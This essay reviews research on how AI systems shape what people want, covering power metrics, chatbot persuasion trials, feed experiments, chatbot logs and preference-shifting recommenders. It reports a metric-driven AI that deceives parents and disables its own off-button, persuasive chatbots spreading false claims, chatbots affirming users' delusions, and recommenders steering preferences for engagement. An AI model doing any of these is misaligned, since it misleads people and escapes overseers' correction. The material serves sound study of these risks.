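A list of capabilities does not measure how much power a person has. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take inspiration from the capability approach to build a numerical measure of human power that an AI system could try to increase. They treat a goal as the set of world states in which it counts as achieved. The system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals people actually have.

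The first formula gives the discounted probability that a person who pursues goal g from state s will achieve it:

C_g(s) = 1 if s satisfies g, and otherwise C_g(s) = γ·E[C_g(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a number between 0 and 1, which makes goals that take longer count for less. If everything ends without the goal being achieved, C is zero. The second formula adds up over all possible goals:

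I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

I is the person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals, and no others, has log₂ k bits. Eight available street plans therefore give 3 bits, and a single plan that the planners will build regardless gives zero. (The small examples here count only final outcomes as goals and ignore the discount.)

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from requirements, including that every goal counts equally and that adding a goal the person can't achieve changes nothing. They use a logarithm so that a person's power over two unrelated matters adds up. They require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1 to reward reliability, and they favour 2. With ζ at 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. With ζ at 1, both would give 1 bit. They also assume that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal,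 and they admit choosing the simple form of the discount for convenience.

The Queen Alice example shows how this measure differs from Harms's local power. She orders the dish she wants 90% of the time, so with reliable servants C is 0.9 for each of three dishes, and her power is log₂(3 × 0.9²), or about 1.3 bits. Replacing cake and broccoli with two dishes she hates raised her local power but leaves this number unchanged. However, because the measure weights all goals equally, her power goes up if broccoli with salt and broccoli without salt are counted as two dishes. Somebody has to decide which goals are different enough to list separately, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a poorly chosen set of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

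The metric also allows for human error. Suppose people are 20 times as likely to pick the option that serves their goal as any particular wrong one. With five options, their power is 1.8 bits. It peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because people with that many options often pick a wrong one. An AI system using the metric would therefore have a reason to keep the number of options manageable.

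The model of human behaviour affects the result in the city too. Residents who want 70% and ask for it get 60%, but a shrewd residents' group would ask for 82.5% and get 70%. The held-fixed test gives 0.8 because it assumes that residents ask for what they want. The power metric could give the maximum score if its model assumes that residents have worked out how the planners behave.

For a whole population, Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers as follows:

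P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h(s))

The sum runs over people h, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one falls to zero, no gain for the other three can make up for the loss. This is a strong commitment to equality, as the paper acknowledges, but an average would let a few very powerful people offset many powerless ones.

They also suggest a middle ground in which the AI learns which goals people probably have and gives those more weight. That might make the AI more useful, but measured power would again rise when people adapt their goals to what they can get. Suppose residents can certainly get a street with 20% for cars and can never get 70%. If the two goals have equal weight, the residents' power is log₂ 0.5, or −1 bit. If the AI instead weights goals by likelihood, and a campaign makes residents 95% likely to want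 20%, their power rises to −0.07 bits. Yet they have no new options, like a prisoner who comes to like his cell. Equal weights may be crude, but they stop a system from raising people's measured power by changing their goals.

Neither version deals with Pettit's guard, because both still count people as having power when they can achieve their goals only with the AI's help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might at some point start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. That assumption would favor actions that leave people able to manage without the system.

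### A veto for every possible self

The power metric avoids choosing between preferences by counting all possible goals. Unambiguous desirability, the rule that ruled out Bob's piano lessons, avoids it by giving every possible version of the person a veto. In symbols, a policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total expected score according to preferences θ, and a set of preferences is reachable if some policy could produce it.

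Suppose Diana's trainer nudges her n times in H steps. Under her tired preferences, this scores 10(H − n) − 100n, while doing nothing scores 10H. The difference is −110n, so even one nudge fails. Under her energetic preferences, doing nothing scores −100H, but it always passes because it is the benchmark.

The condition gets harder to meet as the number of possible selves grows, and some of those selves may be people the system would never create. If the trainer could nag Diana until she hated all advice, that version of her could veto a weather warning today. For a city, the condition would require agreement from everyone the residents could become, so one committed driver among them could block a new bus lane and, once the lane existed, one committed bus passenger could block its removal.

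The condition does allow some influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could encourage either career. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the condition permits the system to encourage either one. It doesn't rank the two careers, so the system may break the tie arbitrarily. The system will then have chosen Taylor's career, although Taylor will be glad of the help either way.

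### Setting goals and getting them

The same thing can happen even when every option stays open. In the extreme version of the city, with its obedient planners and irresistible campaign, all eight street plans remain available, so residents have 3 bits of power both before and after the campaign. They could have a wide road if they wanted one, but the campaign has ensured that they don't want one.

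Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related risk that a system using their metric might give people false beliefs about one another. For instance, it could tell each parent that all the others have agreed to leave their cars at home. If they all believed it and did the same, the street would be safe and everyone could achieve more of their goals. They suggest penalizing such deception, though they aren't sure its result would be bad. They also find that in most versions of a simple model, the system would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. People would keep most of their options but could no longer get rid of the system.

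*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. An option measure covers only the ability to achieve goals and leaves out the ability to set them. The paper calls whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system. If a campaign can give residents any goal it likes, and their votes then reliably achieve that goal, the residents are in effect part of the campaign's system.

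The city's equations can separate the two halves. After twenty steps,

p(20) = 0.12·p(0) + 0.88·m

so moving the planners' favoured figure by 10 points moves what residents want by 8.8 points, while moving the residents' starting view by 10 points moves it by only 1.2. Residents score 0.8 for getting their goals and 0.12 for setting them, and the product is the 0.10 that the feedback test gave. The city with the deaf planners also has a product of 0.10, but its residents score 1 for setting goals and 0.1 for getting them.

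Supporters of option measures can reply that making up one's own mind is itself an option. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, which covers forming one's own idea of a good life and reflecting critically on it. An analyst could similarly add "decide for ourselves what street we want" to the goals in Heitzig and Potham's metric. But with eight street plans and this one extra goal, a campaign that stopped residents from deciding for themselves would lower the metric by only 0.17 bits. If the council instead withdrew four of the plans, the metric would fall by about 0.85 bits, even if residents could still decide for themselves.

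The extra goal also needs a definition, and the 0.12 can't provide one because it doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control, which suggests returning to the experiment of changing the facts and seeing whether residents change their minds. That experiment tests how their preferences form, so it again raises the problem of who should apply the test.

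The answer may also depend on whose control we are measuring. Chin and colleagues allow a group to be an entity that contains its members as smaller entities. When one neighbour talks another into supporting a bus lane, the second neighbour has been influenced, but the city may simply be forming its own preference. It's less clear how to describe the same conversation if an AI system wrote the first neighbour's arguments.

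## How far AI systems and outcomes change what people want, and for how long

The four positions differ in practice only if something is shaping what people want. The model city's rates of adaptation and persuasion are invented, so they can't show how much the difference matters in a real society. That depends on how far AI systems and outcomes change what real people want, and on whether those people later go back to wanting what they did before.

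Most studies measure attitudes, which differ slightly from preferences. An attitude is how much someone favours or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it by asking how far people agree with a statement. A preference ranks outcomes, as when a resident would rather have a quiet street than a parking space. A belief is a view about how things are, such as whether a road charge will reduce traffic. The resident may come to support a road charge because she learns that it reduces traffic, while still preferring a quiet street to a parking space. Almost all the experiments with AI measure attitudes, and few of them can show whether a change in attitude came from a change in belief or in preference.

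### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, users of the social media platform X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

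Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Roughly half of the about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and roughly half of the about 3,750 who started on the algorithmic feed switched it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. This is a small shift, enough to move someone at the median past about 5% of the other participants. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president,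 Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching did not detectably change their party identification or their feelings towards the two parties.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this result, because this part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other.

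Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 20% more common, liberal posts 3% more common and posts by political activists 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to this feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after they turn the algorithm off. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

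The same mechanism might explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users saw quite different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. The Meta study tested the effect of removing an algorithm from people who were used to it, which may be weak evidence of how the algorithm affected them when they first got it.

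This complicates measuring steering, because the result depends on which no-influence condition the auditor chooses. An auditor who compares X with the algorithm to X with it switched off today would find almost no steering, while one who compares it to X with the algorithm never switched on would find some, even though the platform and algorithm are the same. Harms's one-step comparison has a similar weakness late in a campaign.

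The feed also combines two kinds of shaping. It raised the conservative share of political posts both for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) and for Republicans and Independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), which resembles a campaign with a fixed target. It also showed each side more activists from that side, much as the aggregator in Rossi and colleagues' model would.

Followed accounts are a plausible but unproven explanation. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still account for it. The shift also seems to come mostly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The second survey took place while people were still on their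 assigned feeds, so nobody knows how long the new attitudes would have lasted if they had returned to their old feed.

### A few minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Chatbots can argue, which a feed can't do by itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the stance on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

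One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, and a later version by 11.8. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training on text. Making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. If these results carry over to newer systems, developers' choices partly determine the persuasion rate s.

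People who want to persuade others can already hire professionals, so it also matters how AI compares with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held text conversations with either an AI or a human and were not told which. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000.

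The AI systems moved people's attitudes by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. Among people who opposed the stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, and 24% to 34% did after talking with a human. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their score rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

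The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message with no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely could not tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Many participants therefore probably changed their attitudes because their beliefs had changed, and some of their new beliefs were false. Someone who comes to oppose a policy because of an invented statistic may still want the same things as before, and might drop her opposition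 on learning the truth. The measured shift would then overstate how far her preferences had moved, though her vote would still change in the meantime.

One of the four experiments also measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. Giving up money is better evidence of a preference than agreeing with a statement, although £1 is a small amount.

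Not every trial finds an advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues and found practically no difference in persuasion. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Comparing AI with a professionally made video is also different from comparing it with a stranger who is typing, and campaigns already have plenty of videos. Whether AI makes much difference to a real campaign therefore depends on what it replaces.

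Views about well-known candidates seem harder to change than views about policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that, before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, puts the effect at around two to three points out of 100. That is larger than the average effect of political advertising but far smaller than the shifts on policy issues. X's algorithm likewise changed opinions about current events but not party identification. Nature Asia (2025) adds that Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in an ordinary setting.

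### What is left a month or a year later

Several of these trials contacted participants again.

| Trial | Change straight after the conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o on policy issues | about 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% of the change |
| Lin and colleagues, support for a candidate | 2–3 points | 1 month | about a third of the change |
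| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI on policy issues | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
| The same trial, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same trial, AI on donations | 21 pence | 4.5 months | no detectable effect |

The follow-up to the 2026 experiments is the longest. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated the same policy issues again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. An effect of 1.9 points remained, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, or publicly committed to a plan for it in advance, but they analysed it with the models they had preregistered for the main experiments.

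*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that one conversation with a chatbot that defied people's expectations of a political group reduced their polarization, but that the effect was gone at follow-up.

The fading suggests that real people, unlike the city's residents, are pulled back towards their earlier views. But each of these trials measured the effect of a short encounter, and a person who uses a chatbot every day may hear the same side of an issue many times. The effect of that repetition depends on how the influence fades over time, which can't be determined from a single conversation.

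Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and each adds 10 points. If 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total levels off at about 17 points, where the monthly loss equals the gain. But at that rate, almost nothing of a single conversation's effect would remain after ten months, and the 2026 follow-up found almost 2 points. Suppose instead that 2 of the 10 points are permanent and the other 8 shrink each month to a quarter of their previous size. A single conversation then leaves 4 points after one month and 2 after ten, which roughly matches the table. After a year of monthly conversations, the total is about 35 points and still rising.

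These numbers are only illustrations, because the two follow-ups involved different models and issues, the surviving 2 points may be fading slowly, and a twelfth conversation about the same issue would surely add less than the first. But they are a reason to test repeated exposure next, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. *Talk2AI* (2026) takes a step in that direction with a dataset of conversations between 770 Italian adults and AI systems in four successive waves, with persuasion measured after each session.

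### What conversation logs show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in ordinary chatbot use, rather than in experiments where the chatbot is told to change people's politics. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

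They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when those aren't her priorities, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her views.

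A transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and they warn against treating the rates as precise.

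Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In a typical case, a user suspects that people are following him, and the chatbot keeps telling him he is right. Including moderate cases, the rate for all kinds together is about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software, which make up roughly 40% of use.

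Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that in 0.048% of conversations, users had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretting it. They found no cases of distorted value judgments.

Value judgments are the closest of the three to preferences, but the zero offers little reassurance because the method can detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. A person who has fully adopted someone else's values sees no reason to complain, and Sharma and colleagues point out that people can take years to notice such a change in a relationship. Logs are therefore least informative about influence on people's values, which matters most here.

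User ratings don't fill the gap. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had already taken on false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where the signs included regret. The running match has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that predicts what users will like and helps to train a chatbot. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often answers were disempowering, so training with it wouldn't remove them.

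The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may behave differently, users may have grown more comfortable talking about their problems, or different people may be leaving ratings.

The logs also have no comparison group. A woman who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulating her might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have answered just as bluntly. The researchers also couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell whether anyone's views lasted. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) finds the same gap in the wider literature. Most studies record whether people say they use AI for advice or would be willing to, and hardly any examine how repeatedly handing over decisions affects people's ability to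 make them.

### When the outcome comes first

People have lived with policies and economic systems for much longer than with chatbots, and researchers have followed some of the effects for decades.

Stockholm is the closest real case to the model city. From January to the end of July 2006, it ran a trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 20%. In his talk *How to Solve Traffic Jams* (2012), the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson says that about 70% of residents opposed the charge when it started and about 70% later wanted to keep it. Many of those who had changed their minds believed they had supported it all along. If people misremember their earlier views this much, asking them how their opinions have changed is a poor way to measure the change.

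The charge wasn't randomly assigned, and the city had a lively political campaign about it, so experience may not explain the whole shift. But a referendum in September 2006 suggests that people had learned something. The trial had ended and driving in was free again, so the old option was available, roughly as Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning requires. A narrow majority still voted to bring the charge back.

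It is less clear that anyone's preferences changed. Drivers may have wanted less time in traffic all along but not believed that a charge would achieve it. An analyst who treats support for the charge as the preference p will record a very large shift, while one who treats the wish for shorter journeys as p may record none. The amount of shaping measured therefore depends partly on whether the analyst asks about policies or about the results people want from them.

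Deeper preferences probably did change in Germany. The country's postwar border did not follow its inhabitants' views about the welfare state, so the division was something like a natural experiment. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they are ill, old or unemployed. East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did, even after the study allowed for differences in economic circumstances. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was narrowing at a pace that would close it in one to two generations (about 20 to 40 years).

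That gives a very rough real-world value for the adaptation rate. Suppose East Germans needed 30 years to close nine-tenths of the gap between what they wanted and the system they now lived in. They would have to close about 7% of what remained each year, so c would be about 0.07 with steps of one year. The city's invented rate of 0.1 is not far off. (The estimate treats West German views as a stand-in for the new system, and it counts as adaptation whatever East Germans learned from western media and neighbours.)

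Kelly and Enns (2010) describe something closer to circular responsiveness in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*. They compared income inequality in the United States between 1952 and 2006 with the public's policy mood, an index of how liberal or conservative people's answers are across many survey questions. When inequality rose, people with low incomes became more conservative, as did people with high incomes, although one might expect rising inequality to increase demand for redistribution, at least among the poor. A government that follows public opinion could look perfectly responsive at every step of the resulting cycle, in which it would redistribute less, inequality would rise further, and opinion would move again.

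The evidence for this loop is weaker than the German evidence because it comes from about fifty annual observations in one country, made while the parties, the media and the economy were all changing. If politicians and commentators persuaded people that inequality was acceptable, the shift belongs under s rather than c.

### Seven weeks against thirty years

The AI studies are much shorter than these. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks. The longest chatbot follow-up came ten months after a conversation that typically took 14 minutes, and the analysis of Claude's logs looked at each conversation separately. East Germans lived under communism for more than forty years, and their views were still distinct more than a decade after it ended. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would also build up gradually, through many systems at once.

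Studies of this length could easily miss a slow influence. Suppose what people want starts 50 points from some target, and an AI system closes 5% of the remaining distance each year. After seven weeks they will have moved about a third of a point, which an experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss. After thirty years they will have moved 39 points. A study could also overstate the long-term influence, because a 13-point shift measured straight after a conversation may be nearly gone by the following year. The AI experiments can't yet show whether the measures of influence will diverge over decades, and the older evidence about outcomes suggests only that preferences can move a long way in that time.

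## Whether the uninfluenced course of preferences can be estimated

In the model city, analysts can calculate the baseline path by removing the campaign from the equation. In a real city, they have no such equation, and they can't survey the residents of a world in which the campaign never ran. They have to infer what people would have wanted from data on people who have already been influenced, or find people the influence hasn't reached.

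### Why matching opinion to outcomes isn't enough

The cheapest data are records of what people want and what they get. Suppose an analyst has both for many cities. Let p be the share of street space that residents want for cars and y the share that cars get, each measured as a difference from the average city. Influence may run both ways:

y = a·p + u

p = c·y + v

As before, a is responsiveness and c is adaptation, but here everything happens at once instead of in steps. The disturbance u stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as how wide the old streets are. The disturbance v stands for everything else that affects preferences, such as how common asthma is. Assume for now that u and v are independent. Solving the two equations together gives

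y = (a·v + u) / (1 − ac)

p = (v + c·u) / (1 − ac)

To measure responsiveness, the analyst would normally regress y on p, which means finding the straight line that best predicts the outcome from the preference. The slope of that line is the covariance of y and p divided by the variance of p. The factor 1 − ac cancels, which leaves

slope = [a·Var(v) + c·Var(u)] / [Var(v) + c²·Var(u)]

If preferences don't adapt, c is zero and the slope equals a, as the analyst hopes. But suppose councils ignore residents completely (a = 0), residents' wishes move half a point for every point the street changes (c = 0.5), and u and v have equal variances. The slope is then 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The analyst would report that councils give residents 4 points for every 10 they ask for, when councils actually give residents nothing. The textbook *Introductory Econometrics* calls this error simultaneity bias.

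Adding more cities doesn't remove the bias, because very different sets of cities can produce the same data. In the example, if u and v each have a variance of 1, then y has a variance of 1, p has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 0.5. Every row of this table gives exactly those values for y and p. The last column shows what residents would want if their streets were average, in a city where they both want and have 10 points more than average for cars.

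| Responsiveness a | Adaptation c | Var(u) | Var(v) | What residents would want with average streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 points above average |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 7.2 points above |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 points above |
| 0.8 | −0.83 | 1 | 2.78 | 18.3 points above |

In the last row, residents react against what they get, which hides how responsive the planners are. The same records could therefore come from either planners who ignore everyone or planners who nearly always comply, and each possibility implies a different baseline.

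Breznau (2018), in *Simultaneous Feedback Models with Macro-Comparative Cross-Sectional Data*, explains that there are two effects to estimate but only one covariance to estimate them from. The usual remedy is to find an instrumental variable for each effect, meaning something outside the loop that directly affects only one side. If a court orders some cities to narrow their car lanes for reasons unrelated to opinion, the resulting change in what residents want can be used to estimate c. To estimate a, the analyst needs something that changes residents' wishes but doesn't affect the council in any other way. A rise in petrol prices may not meet this condition, because it could also reduce the council's income from parking.

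Breznau also requires the effects to be stable over the period studied. In his example, more farmland reduces hunger, and hunger leads people to farm more land. These two effects may be steady for years, but a technology that raises the yield of each acre changes them. A persuasive AI system introduced partway through the period would also make the effects unstable.

A campaign aimed at both planners and residents breaks the assumption that u and v are independent. If it accounts for half the variance of each, the slope is 0.5 even when a and c are both zero. Min, Zhang and Luo (2025) take a method for dealing with hidden common causes of this kind and extend it to effects that run both ways. It uses proxies, measured variables that carry information about the hidden cause, as advertising spending might for the campaign. The proxies have to satisfy certain conditions, so the method includes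 a test of how much the results change if they don't.

### What political research finds

Political scientists have tried several ways out of this loop. Ahrens (2024), in *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking*, reviews the results and divides the field into two camps. One treats opinion as exogenous, assuming that people work out what they want from their income, job and social position, and then vote for it. The other treats opinion as partly endogenous, because most people know little about specific policies and take their lead from parties and politicians they trust.

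Many studies support the exogenous view, but most show only that voters' preferences and governments' policies move together. Ahrens points out that a shared cause, or policies that shape preferences, could produce the same pattern. Some studies offer better evidence. A few use political institutions and the make-up of the electorate as instruments, and they find that opinion affects policy. One of these, *Positive Returns and Equilibrium* (Breznau 2017), models opinion and social policy as causes of each other. Other studies follow opinion and policy over time and find that changes in opinion often predict later changes in policy, but not the reverse.

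Both methods have weaknesses. An ageing electorate may be a poor instrument because it can raise pension spending automatically, whatever voters think of pensions. As Druckman's work suggested, knowing that opinion changed first doesn't show who changed it.

The evidence that politicians shape opinion comes from stronger designs. In one experiment, David Broockman and Daniel Butler had American legislators send their constituents official messages in which the legislator's position varied at random. Constituents moved towards the position in the message, even when it came with little justification and clashed with their earlier views. Other studies use surveys that questioned the same people before and after a party suddenly reversed its position. When the Danish Liberals and the Danish People's Party unexpectedly changed their stance on unemployment insurance, their supporters became more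 hostile to the insurance, while supporters of other parties didn't. Ahrens considers this evidence about as convincing as social science can get.

The Danish surveys convincingly estimate what a party's supporters would have thought if the party had kept its old position, using supporters of other parties to track how opinion was moving in general. This provides a baseline for one reversal on one issue. But the party had also helped shape its supporters' opinions in the years before the reversal, and the surveys can't remove that earlier influence. Such designs can show that politicians move opinion, but not how much of today's opinion they produced.

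Ahrens concludes that opinion is an "elastic corridor". Parties can shift voters' views within limits, and occasionally shift the limits themselves, but they lose votes if they take positions outside them. The limits are mostly set by core beliefs, such as how equal a society should be, which form in childhood and early adulthood and change little afterwards. Parties have more room to move opinion when an issue is obscure or complicated than when it is prominent and easy to understand.

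Core beliefs are too vague to predict what people would want without the influence. Someone who firmly believes that streets should be safe for children could support giving cars 20% of the space or 50%. Core beliefs may also change over the longest periods, since people who grow up under an influence form their core beliefs under it.

### Estimating the baseline from what users click

Recommender systems offer much richer data than politics, because the company running one can record everything each user saw and chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate from such records how a recommender changes its users' preferences.

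The method infers preferences from choices, so it needs an assumption about how one leads to the other. In the experiments, a user's preference and every item are directions on a circle. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. When the recommender shows a slate, or list of items, the probability that the user picks a given kind of item is proportional to

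(its share of the slate) × exp(β × its value)

where β is how consistently the user picks what they like. If half the slate matches perfectly and half is the exact opposite, a user with a β of 1 picks a match 88% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 almost always does.

A neural network then takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's next preference as a set of probabilities. The formula above turns these probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users made, so it requires no data on their true preferences.

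To forecast how a new recommender would affect a user's preferences, the analyst starts with a real user's history. The new recommender produces a slate, the network simulates a choice from it, and the analyst adds both to the history for the next round. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences.

This forecast starts with users whom the old recommender has already influenced. To estimate what they would have wanted if they had used a different recommender from the start, Carroll and colleagues add two more networks. One works backwards from a user's later choices to their initial preference. The other simulates forwards from that estimate under the alternative recommender. No data set shows what the same users would have done under a recommender they didn't have, so this network learns by reconstructing what they did under the one they had. It receives only the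 initial preference, not the user's expectations or anything else that might affect how the preference develops.

Somebody must still decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues propose two "safe shifts". One is no change, and the other is the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random items. The random feed stands in for an ideal they can't test, in which a user could look at everything available and choose freely. During training, the penalised recommender's score for each item a user picks is the sum of the item's values under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with the random feed.

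The table shows the totals for recommenders that plan only for the next choice and for those that plan for the long term.

| Recommender | Current preference | Initial preference | Random-feed preference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
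| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender gets the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that make them easy to please. Their eventual choices have negative value when judged by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The penalty prevents most of this but reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

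The penalised long-term recommender also suits users' initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). The penalty subtracts the gap between the current score and the safe ones, so it becomes a bonus when the gap is negative. The recommender can therefore gain by serving a preference the user no longer holds, which is a mild form of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that keeps people's preferences static.

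The figures above rely on exact knowledge of how users work, but an analyst would have only the networks' estimates. If we measure steering as the current score minus the random-feed score, the published figures give the following amounts for the long-term recommenders.

| Long-term recommender | True steering | Estimated steering |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users themselves | 8.6 | 3.5 |
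| No penalty, trained on the networks' imitation of them | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| With penalty, trained on the users themselves | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| With penalty, trained on the imitation | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The estimates correctly separate the manipulative recommenders from the others, which is useful for deciding which one to release. But they understate the steering by the manipulative ones by 39% to 59%, so a regulator who needed to know the amount of steering would get a number that was far too low in the worst cases.

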